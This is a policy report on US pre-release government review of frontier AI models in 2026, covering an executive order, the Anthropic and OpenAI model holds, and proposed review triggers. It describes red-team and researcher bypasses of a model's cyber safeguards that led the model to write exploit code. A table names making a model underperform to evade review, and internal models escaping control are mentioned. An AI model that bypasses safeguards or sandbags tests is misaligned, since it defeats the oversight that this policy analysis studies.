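# Government Review of Frontier AI Models Before Release: Making It Independent, Technically Credible and Fast

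## What government review before release means and how the United States came to it

In a pre-deployment review, a government, or someone acting for it, examines a new AI model before its developer releases it widely. Reviewers assess whether the model could help people do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making biological weapons, and whether the company's precautions would stop them. In 2024 the US government agreed to test models from two companies that volunteered. On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary system covering the most capable models. By December 2026 members of Congress had drafted bills that would let officials block a release.

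A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and draft contracts, so its maker cannot list its uses in advance the way a drug company can name the disease a pill treats. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides whether to release it. Two of the best-known developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude.

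Developers often release a model in steps. A developer may use it inside the company for months, then give a few outside organisations access, and only later sell it to everyone. Giving a limited group access first is called a staged release. A closed model stays on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can still withdraw it or add protections after release. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that make up the model, and anyone can download and run them. Nobody can recall those copies if a reviewer finds a problem a week later.

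An evaluation is a test of a model. In a capability evaluation, testers give the model difficult or dangerous tasks and record what it can do. In a safeguard evaluation, they try to bypass the protections against misuse, such as training that makes the model refuse certain requests, filters that scan its inputs and outputs, and checks on who holds an account. The results of both depend on how hard the testers try. A model that fails a hacking task at the first attempt may complete it with better instructions, more computing time or the right software tools. The effort to bring out a model's full ability is called elicitation.

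### Four strengths of review

Governments can attach more or less force to the same tests. Voluntary testing is the weakest arrangement. A developer can decline to hand over a model, or release it before the testers finish, and the findings are not binding. The testers' influence depends on the developer's goodwill and on the embarrassment a bad result would cause, which is slight if the results stay secret.

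Mandatory testing without power to block removes the developer's choice about submitting the model and leaves it the choice about releasing. The reviewer's lever is information. Car crash tests show how such a lever can work. As ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes them, government researchers run cars carrying dummies into walls, analyse the data and share it with the public. (The same agency also prescribes national safety standards, so the comparison holds only for the tests.)

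A waiting period with a deadline is the mildest form of binding review, meaning review whose result can legally delay, condition or stop a release. The developer must notify the government and hold the model back for a fixed number of days, then may release it unless officials have objected. The default outcome, which is what happens if the reviewer has not decided, therefore favours the developer. A licence reverses this default because the developer may not release a model until the government approves it. A slow or understaffed reviewer then holds up every model it has not reached.

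Actual proposals mix these forms. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared three bills before Congress, all of which would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and contains no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Hashim and colleagues rate SAFE the strongest of the three, even though MONITOR is the one with the licence, so a review's strength evidently also depends on who does the testing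 and how early. The starting date matters too, and most of SAFE's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once.

### Credibility, independence and speed

A review has to be technically credible, independent of developers and fast, whatever its legal force. It is credible if its tests would find what a skilled attacker would find and outside experts would accept its method. It is independent if the developer does not control who tests the model, what they examine or what they conclude. It is fast enough if its results arrive in time to affect the release and it does not delay a harmless model for long.

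These requirements conflict. Suppose a developer plans to release a model in three weeks, and officials want to know whether it can break into a hospital's network. The first attempts fail, which may mean that the model cannot do it or that the testers have not yet given it the right tools. The developer's engineers could set up those tools in two days because they have worked with the model for months, but then the government's answer would depend on help from the company with the most to gain from a reassuring result. If the testers build the tools themselves, the answer will be independent, but the work will take two of the three weeks. If they skip the work, they will meet the date with a finding that no expert should trust. More staff and money would ease the conflict, since a well-equipped team could do much of this work before the model arrives.

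### From testing agreements to an executive order

Government review of AI models in the United States began as a voluntary arrangement. President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to the US AI Safety Institute, a small body inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced that the institute would give the two companies feedback on possible safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart, now the AI Security Institute. The companies were not required to act on the feedback.

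Trump rescinded Biden's order soon after returning to office in January 2025. In February, Fortune (2025) noted that the institute had survived the rescission but called it "effectively done for" because the administration reportedly planned to fire as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. But in June, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept testing models and published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, although observers had expected it to turn from safety to accelerating AI development.

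The rest of the administration's AI policy had moved away from review. The law firm Ropes & Gray lists the steps: orders on AI education and on technology exports, a December 2025 order directing agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and a March 2026 proposal for a single national standard. The direction changed in May 2026, when CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI that allow it to evaluate models before public release and again afterwards. The department had also renegotiated the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* noted that the announcement came a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models, meaning government approval before release.

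The order followed about a month later and was this president's first to include pre-deployment evaluation. Ropes & Gray describe it as the administration's first direct engagement with such evaluation, but CAISI's agreements in May came before it.

### What section 3 of the order provides

Most of the order, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, concerns the defence of government and private computer systems. Section 3 covers the review of new models. In it, Trump gave three departments 60 days to build the review system: the Treasury; the Department of War, acting through the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency; and Homeland Security, acting through the director of its cybersecurity agency, CISA. The Commerce Department, which had the testing agreements, has an advisory role: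 the three departments must consult it, acting through the director of NIST, among others.

The officials' first task is to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that yields comparable scores. It measures only advanced cyber capabilities. The officials must also set a threshold, and a model that passes it is a "covered frontier model". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would fall outside the definition.

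The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the President's science and technology assistant, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. Ropes & Gray calls this a significant institutional choice because an intelligence agency, rather than a civilian regulator, takes the lead in judging commercial products. Because the criteria are secret, developers may not know in advance whether a model will meet the threshold, and the public cannot comment on the criteria, though it usually can when federal agencies set standards.

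The same officials must work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under it, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. It can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property. The developer and the government can together choose "trusted partners", the organisations that may use the model early. The stated purposes of early use are secure innovation and stronger cybersecurity for critical infrastructure. Presumably, early use is meant to give defenders time to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get the same tool.

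The order provides for government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners". Many reports misstate this timing. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* describes access for up to 30 days before models are "released", and CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes previews before release to the public. If a developer plans to give a model to its partners on 1 September, government access can begin on 2 August. General release comes later, perhaps in mid-September and perhaps in November, because the order sets no length for the partner stage. The government could therefore get access well over 30 days before the public does, and officials could keep learning from the partners' experience during that time. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered only a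 week would still comply with the order's text.

Under its final clause, nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. This places the order at the level of voluntary testing. The clause does not ban licensing, however, because it applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the authority agencies already have under other laws. Under section 5, the order also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if officials kept a model longer than the 30 days.

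The arrangement may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. Ropes & Gray warned that voluntary schemes with broad participation tend to become an expected standard of care, and that companies which stay out may face informal pressure. Within the month the government had held back models from two developers, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" for that model, according to McNeal (2026) in *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*. In December Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's licence would in effect formalise what the administration was already doing. This is a judgement about the administration's conduct, as the text of the order contains no approval requirement.

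### The framework of August 2026

The 60 days ended on 1 August 2026, and the following Monday a White House official told Axios that the framework "was complete by the deadline". The White House did not publish it, although policymakers had expected to see it. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. The official said that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the administration would broadcast them to everyone.

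Most of what is publicly known about the framework's contents comes from Axios' *Scoop*, which relies on unnamed people who attended or heard about a White House meeting with companies on 4 August. They said the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". This definition is vaguer than the order's, which ties coverage to a score on a cyber benchmark. It is also narrower in one respect, because the order does not distinguish between closed and open models. It is unclear from the reporting how the two definitions fit together.

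The framework does not cover open-weight models at all, and an explicit provision says it may not be read as restricting open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*, which makes it the best supported of the leaked details. Many companies with less advanced systems also seemed likely to fall outside the framework.

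Under the framework, the government would guard against theft or leaks by keeping covered models in high-security environments, limiting employees' access to them during the 30-day review and keeping detailed logs of who used them. Various administration officials would conduct the review, with no single office in charge. Axios could not establish which organisations would qualify as trusted partners, or whether any foreign government would.

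Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. This makes technical sense because a test of an early version may reveal little about the finished product. But the order refers to models "under development", and a developer that waits until a model is nearly finished has little time left to change it if testers find a serious problem.

Pressure to publish the framework came from several sides in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the text released, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview given to large companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September. In October, *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation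 of American Scientists, 2026) argued more generally that nobody should accept the high-stakes outputs of AI "entirely on the basis of institutional faith". There is no known report that the framework was published or revised between then and early December.

The August framework's first use is equally hard to date. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at the beginning of September, its president, Greg Brockman, cited a US government review of the model. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) noted that this review was voluntary and disclaimed preclearance. That would fit either the August framework or CAISI's testing agreements, and outsiders cannot tell which applied because neither a text nor a result is public.

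The administration's later steps bypassed the framework more than they built on it. On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Under this one-page pledge, which Trump called "morally binding", the companies would police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signers are to put their models through four layers of checks, including evaluation by outsiders and supervision by an independent board, and that the text mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Trump also ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

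Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* lists its four leaders as the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the head of the federal personnel office and the Department of War's chief technology officer. The group adopted its charter at its first meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reported that the group commissioned a study of AI risks at the meeting and discussed no new laws or rules. One of the leaders, Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and other incidents. Hashim and colleagues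 reported that by 4 December the Force had also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

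## What happened when Washington held back two companies' models in June 2026

In June 2026, while officials were still writing the procedures that Executive Order 14409 called for, the Trump administration held back models from Anthropic and OpenAI. It ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to two models already in use, and the company took both offline worldwide for almost three weeks. It asked OpenAI to launch its next model, GPT-5.6, only to customers the government had approved, and the public got access 13 days later.

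### The order against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes that model as better than any other model, and all but the most skilled human experts, at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic offered it only to members of Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend computer systems. Fable 5 was for general use, so its safeguards had to stop users from accessing the model's hacking abilities.

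Before Fable 5 launched, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A universal jailbreak is a technique for getting round a model's safeguards across a wide range of forbidden tasks. But AISI's red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote on launch day that the team had extracted malicious answers within a few hours and, after two more days, could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task. AISI regarded this as "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026).

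The reported trigger was a separate finding by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. They got past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, and the model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Herrera and Nolan (2026) in *The week that changed AI*, Amazon notified Anthropic, and on Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom he told that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models. At least five other companies contacted senior officials by Friday morning, according to The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown*, which cites Axios. It is unclear whether Amazon had tested the model on its own initiative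 or because the government had asked for feedback.

On Friday officials told Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined, arguing in several calls that the bypass was narrow. The two sides disagree about how much notice the company had. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* describes about 24 hours of attempts to persuade Anthropic to take the model down voluntarily. A source familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that it had 90 minutes and no earlier sign of a national security concern. Reports also differ on whether those 90 minutes came before the formal order, as Herrera and Nolan write, or after it, as The Decoder does.

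The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. It required the company to get a Commerce Department licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no basis for the restrictions, according to the Bloomberg story in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, because export law can treat releasing technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had switched both models off for everyone by 10 p.m.

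Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It lets the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) privately notify a single company that it needs a licence, with immediate effect and without public rulemaking. Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

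It is doubtful that export law covers access to Fable 5, because a user sends text to Anthropic's computers and gets text back but never receives the model itself. On 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thought the legal authority plausible, partly because some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter weakened this argument, because Lutnick had restricted the models and not particular answers. He had also relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, such as Russia and China, to restrict access for every foreigner. BIS had earlier classed cloud computing, which resembles access to a model over the internet, as a service outside its export regulations.

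### How Anthropic got its models back

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. When the talks resumed, co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction, according to Wingrove and Metz (2026) in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*.

On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The list covered over 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees also regained access, but the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June the department lifted the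 controls on both models, and Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

The technical fix was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks potentially harmful requests and answers. According to Anthropic, it blocks the technique Amazon reported more than 99% of the time, but that figure covers only that technique. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. When it blocks a request, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

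CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Its verdict is public only through Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If accurate, this is awkward for the administration, because the praise covers the safeguards that officials had treated as too weak on 12 June. CAISI's own account would help, but Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* relays reports that officials had told CAISI, days after the June executive order, to stop publishing its model evaluations.

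Lutnick wrote in the withdrawal letter that Anthropic had also agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), which draws on Reuters' reporting. He could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

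Anthropic's announcement is more detailed. For models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, the company will give designated government partners early access to the model and its safeguards, and its staff will work alongside the government's testers. It will notify officials when it finds significant jailbreaks and set aside computing power for government tests and research. It also offered to help develop a voluntary security standard for the industry. Much of this resembles what Executive Order 14409 invites developers to do, but Anthropic agreed to it while two of its most important products were under government control.

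### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before the launch. It knew it might have to stagger the release but did not expect to need officials' approval for each customer. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reported that two White House offices had asked for this, one headed by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken to Lutnick the day before. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. An unnamed source said the reason was GPT-5.6's "Mythos-like" capability.

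The preview opened to around 20 companies on 26 June, Axios reported in *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) gives OpenAI's account of the approval process, in which the company shared names and the government gave feedback.

OpenAI went along with the request, but wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not "become the long-term default" because restricted access keeps the best tools from ordinary users, foreign partners and the people who defend computer networks. It accepted a short delay as the best route to a broad release while the administration worked out a repeatable process.

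CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had approved the release, and OpenAI released the model to everyone on 9 July. Altman said the company had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). That is some evidence that the review improved the product. But it is unclear from his remarks whether the testers had found dangerous weaknesses or asked for minor adjustments, and a chief executive has reason to flatter officials who will also review his company's next model.

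A White House official denied that there had been any green light. "No such permission is required or granted," the official told Axios, adding that companies alone decide when and how widely to release. This was formally correct for OpenAI, which had not been served with an order. But OpenAI had just seen a competitor lose two products after declining a request. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, made the connection explicit, telling a House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the pathway in the June executive order (S&P Global, 2026).

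### The security case and the charge of political leverage

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He said that a trusted partner had shown a way around Fable's safeguards, that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, and that export controls were a reluctant last resort. He also said the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" operable. This fear had some basis. Anthropic itself had held back the first Mythos model in April as too dangerous for general release, and AISI had made progress against Fable's safeguards independently of Amazon. According to Digital Today, the NSA also reviewed Amazon's findings before the order, and the administration judged the evidence sufficient.

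Officials had already been worried about who was using Mythos. They had approved 111 organisations for access, and Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. The Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, reported that one addition was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. This dispute may explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The Amazon finding does not explain this, because it concerned safeguards on Fable 5, while Mythos 5 was available only to selected organisations and had fewer safeguards to get round.

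A more alarming report, that a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique, deserves little weight. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* Anthropic's model, noted that the original Semafor story did not establish what evidence the government had, and that Anthropic said officials never raised Chinese access to Mythos with the company.

Anthropic's best reply was to test whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. Many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of them. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. Anthropic had a stake in the findings and chose the reviewer, but other researchers with access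 to the report could repeat the tests.

The tests show that this bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. Officials seem to have been asking what a worse bypass would give attackers. One told Axios that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because they were less capable than Mythos. By that reasoning, a flaw in Fable's safeguards matters even if it has not yet exposed anything dangerous, because those safeguards restrict access to a more capable model. AISI's partial success is more relevant to this question than Amazon's report, but there is no public sign that the officials relied on it.

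The charge of political leverage rests mainly on the administration's earlier quarrel with Anthropic. In February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. The company wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In March the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", a label that Anthropic is challenging in court. Kahn (2026) noted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael had also publicly attacked the company. After the order, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth wrote that every passing day proved the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the administration, could not tell whether the order was aimed specifically at Anthropic or came from extreme hawkishness about national security.

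Hegseth's remark shows that a senior official was pleased, but Hegseth did not issue the order. No published account cites a document or witness tying Lutnick's decision to the contract dispute, and Sacks denied a link. Some facts also suggest that the order was not a vendetta. The warning came from one of Anthropic's investors, and the administration lifted the controls after 18 days. Two weeks after the order, it also held back a model from OpenAI, whose chief executive had sat beside Trump at the G7 summit on 17 June. OpenAI was treated more gently, but it had not yet released its model and it agreed to wait, so the difference is weak evidence of favouritism.

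The security fear was probably enough to prompt some kind of intervention. It is much harder to say whether the government would have used such a blunt measure so quickly against a company it liked.

### How the two decisions measure up

Both decisions were fast, and both left outsiders very little to check.

| | Anthropic: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI: GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | None | None |
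| Named decision-maker | Lutnick, who signed the letters | None; two White House offices made the request |
| Written reasons | None in the order; brief grounds for lifting it | None published |
| Test evidence | None published by the government; Anthropic published its own comparison | None published by the government; OpenAI published its own evaluations |
| Time taken | About a day to impose, 18 days to lift | 13 days from preview to general release, after a month of government previews |
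| Right of appeal | None known; Anthropic could apply for a licence | None known |

The closest thing to a criterion was Mythos's capability level. The official who spoke to Axios said that any future model crossing that level would have to go through the government before release, and officials then gave much the same reason for holding back GPT-5.6. The administration may therefore have applied a consistent rule, but no developer could have looked it up. Much also appears to depend on where the threshold is set. In its own evaluations, OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 "High" for cybersecurity, one level below "Critical", because in tests on two web browsers the model found flaws but did not build a complete working attack by itself.

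Anthropic at least knew who had made the decision. Kessler told Congress that there was no interagency review before Lutnick's letter and that the rules did not require one. He insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks, and said that CAISI made such assessments. He did not describe the results. The order came only about a day after Jassy's conversation with Bessent, so the evaluation was either very brief or mostly done before the Amazon report.

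Neither company had much opportunity to appeal. Anthropic could have applied for a licence, but that meant asking the same department for permission when it disputed needing a licence at all. Another company, Legion Legaltech, challenged the order in federal court on 23 June. OpenAI had no formal decision to contest, because the government maintained that it had not made one.

Washington acted quickly, but on models it already knew. US testers had worked on Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch, and officials had known GPT-5.6 for a month before the preview. The two cases therefore show that officials who already know a model can restrict it in a day and settle terms for its release within three weeks, but not that a government can assess an unfamiliar model in two weeks. The models' return does not show whether the government was right to restrict them, because Anthropic may have repaired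 a real danger or the government may have backed away from a false alarm. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), four House members, two from each party, had asked which technical evaluations lay behind the order, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the department had tested them all against the same standard. The answers would help distinguish a real danger from a false alarm.

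## Deciding which models are reviewed and what the reviewer can do

A rules-based review needs a trigger, which is a fact about a model or its developer that makes the model subject to review. In June 2026, the US government had no public trigger. A law could base one on the computing power used to train the model, the developer's revenue or spending, the model's measured abilities, or an official's decision to designate the model.

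| Trigger | Who can verify it | How soon anyone knows | How a developer could avoid it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, its cloud provider, or an auditor with the computing logs | Before training starts | Train a small model on a larger one's answers, or use more efficient methods | Dangerous models that needed little compute |
| Revenue or spending | Accountants and tax authorities | When the accounts close | Move the work to a separate company, or put off charging customers | Rich laboratories without products |
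| Measured capability | Skilled testers with access to the model | After training, perhaps weeks after | Submit an early version, or make the model underperform | Dangers the tests do not measure |
| Government designation | Nobody outside government, unless the criteria are public | Whenever officials decide | Lobby, or keep the model quiet | Models officials have not heard of |

### Compute, money and measured ability

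Legislators like compute as a measure because it is available early. Engineers estimate it by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text, then multiplying by about six arithmetic operations. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector can check such a figure against the hardware. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 of them for about three months, which a cloud provider would notice.

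The model in this example would fall between two proposed thresholds. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the July text of H.R. 9925, defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) sets the threshold at 10²⁵. When Anthropic earlier endorsed SB 53, a California transparency law that uses the higher figure, it called that figure an acceptable starting point but warned that it might miss some powerful models.

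Training compute becomes a less reliable indicator of danger as methods improve. The bill counts later fine-tuning as well as the original run, but its definition does not mention the compute behind a larger model whose answers a developer uses to train a smaller one. More seriously, the regulator can raise the compute thresholds but not lower them. The bill also requires the regulator to set thresholds that cover the models that present catastrophic risk, and these two rules will conflict if 10²⁵ operations one day produce a model as capable as 10²⁶ produce now. Anthropic expects the compute needed for a dangerous model to fall over time, and suggests that a capability threshold may then make sense.

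Money thresholds mostly serve to spare small companies. In the FRONTIER Act, a "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the previous three years. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A developer must meet both tests, so a laboratory that had raised billions but sold nothing would escape the heavier duties, though it would still have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents. Anthropic's version would cover such a laboratory because a developer needs to meet only one of its tests, which are more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or more than $1 billion a year in research spending.

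A capability test measures the dangerous abilities that a review is meant to find, but it can't be done until the model has been trained, and it depends on the testers' skill. It also has to test for the right danger, and the classified threshold in Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking. A sensible arrangement would probably be for developers to tell the government when they plan a training run above a compute threshold, for reviewers to test the resulting model, and for restrictions to apply only if it has dangerous abilities. Officials would still need the power to designate a small model for review if it turned out to be dangerous, but they should have to explain each use of that power.

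### Open-weight and internal models

Review before release matters most for open-weight models, because review after release cannot prevent any harm. The administration's August framework excludes these models. Under the FRONTIER Act, publishing the weights of an existing model can count as a "substantial modification", in which case the developer must publish a new report with its risk assessments. An emergency order under the bill would also cover altered versions of a model and later models trained largely on its outputs. But the order would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so it would not apply to anyone else who had already downloaded the weights.

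A related gap is that developers cannot report incidents they cannot see, and they see very little once a model's weights are released (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). A reviewer also learns little from testing an open model's safeguards, since users can train many of them away. It is more useful to test what the model can do without them.

A review triggered by public release misses models used only inside a company, which can still be stolen, escape their developer's control, or speed up the development of their successors. The July bill requires large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and its emergency power covers both internal use and development. Anthropic proposes that developers' six-monthly risk reports cover internal models that are substantially riskier than the public ones. The SAFE AI Act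 goes furthest and would have the government test models before internal use begins. According to Hashim and colleagues, it would also let CAISI make companies limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

### From private advice to refusal

A reviewer that has finished its tests can advise the developer privately, publish a report, set conditions on the release, delay it or refuse it. In the United States, the stronger the power, the more it needs legislation, because an executive order can direct federal agencies but cannot by itself impose duties on a private company.

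Private advice needs only an agreement, such as those CAISI already has. Officials can also publish tests of any model they can buy or download, as CAISI did with DeepSeek. To publish tests of an unreleased model, they would need the developer's consent or a statute, because federal law makes it a crime for officials to disclose a company's confidential information without legal authority. Old statutes can sometimes be stretched to compel information. For example, President Biden's 2023 order used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to require reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

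The government can get a developer to accept conditions by agreement, or by insisting on them as a customer. To impose conditions on the developer's sales to everyone else, or to delay or refuse a release, it needs a law written for that purpose or must be willing to use one written for another purpose, as it did with export law in June. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, called it a serious problem that the government's response to one AI developer was heavy-handed and relied on improvised powers, with "no due process for the affected company".

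If the reviewer gave written reasons for its decisions, the developer would know what to fix, later developers would know what standard they have to meet, and a court could review the reasoning. The right to appeal matters more for its effect on officials than for the decisions it reverses, because officials who expect to be asked for evidence have to gather it before they act.

The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed procedure of this kind. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack or help with a biological weapon. The Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which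 would require only a preliminary determination and last at most 45 days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with new findings.

If this had been the law on 12 June 2026, Lutnick would have had to give Anthropic notice and a chance to fix the weakness, or explain in writing why there was no time. Anthropic could have demanded a hearing and received a decision within 30 days. At the hearing, Lutnick would have had to disclose the information behind the order and show "adequate evidence" for it. Congressional committees would have received a copy of the order within three days.

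But except on a constitutional claim, courts may review a provisional order only after a final one follows. The controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days and could have begun and ended within the provisional period, so the bill would have given Anthropic reasons and a hearing, but probably no judicial review. The bill requires publication of a decision to rescind a provisional order, but does not require the Secretary to publish the order itself.

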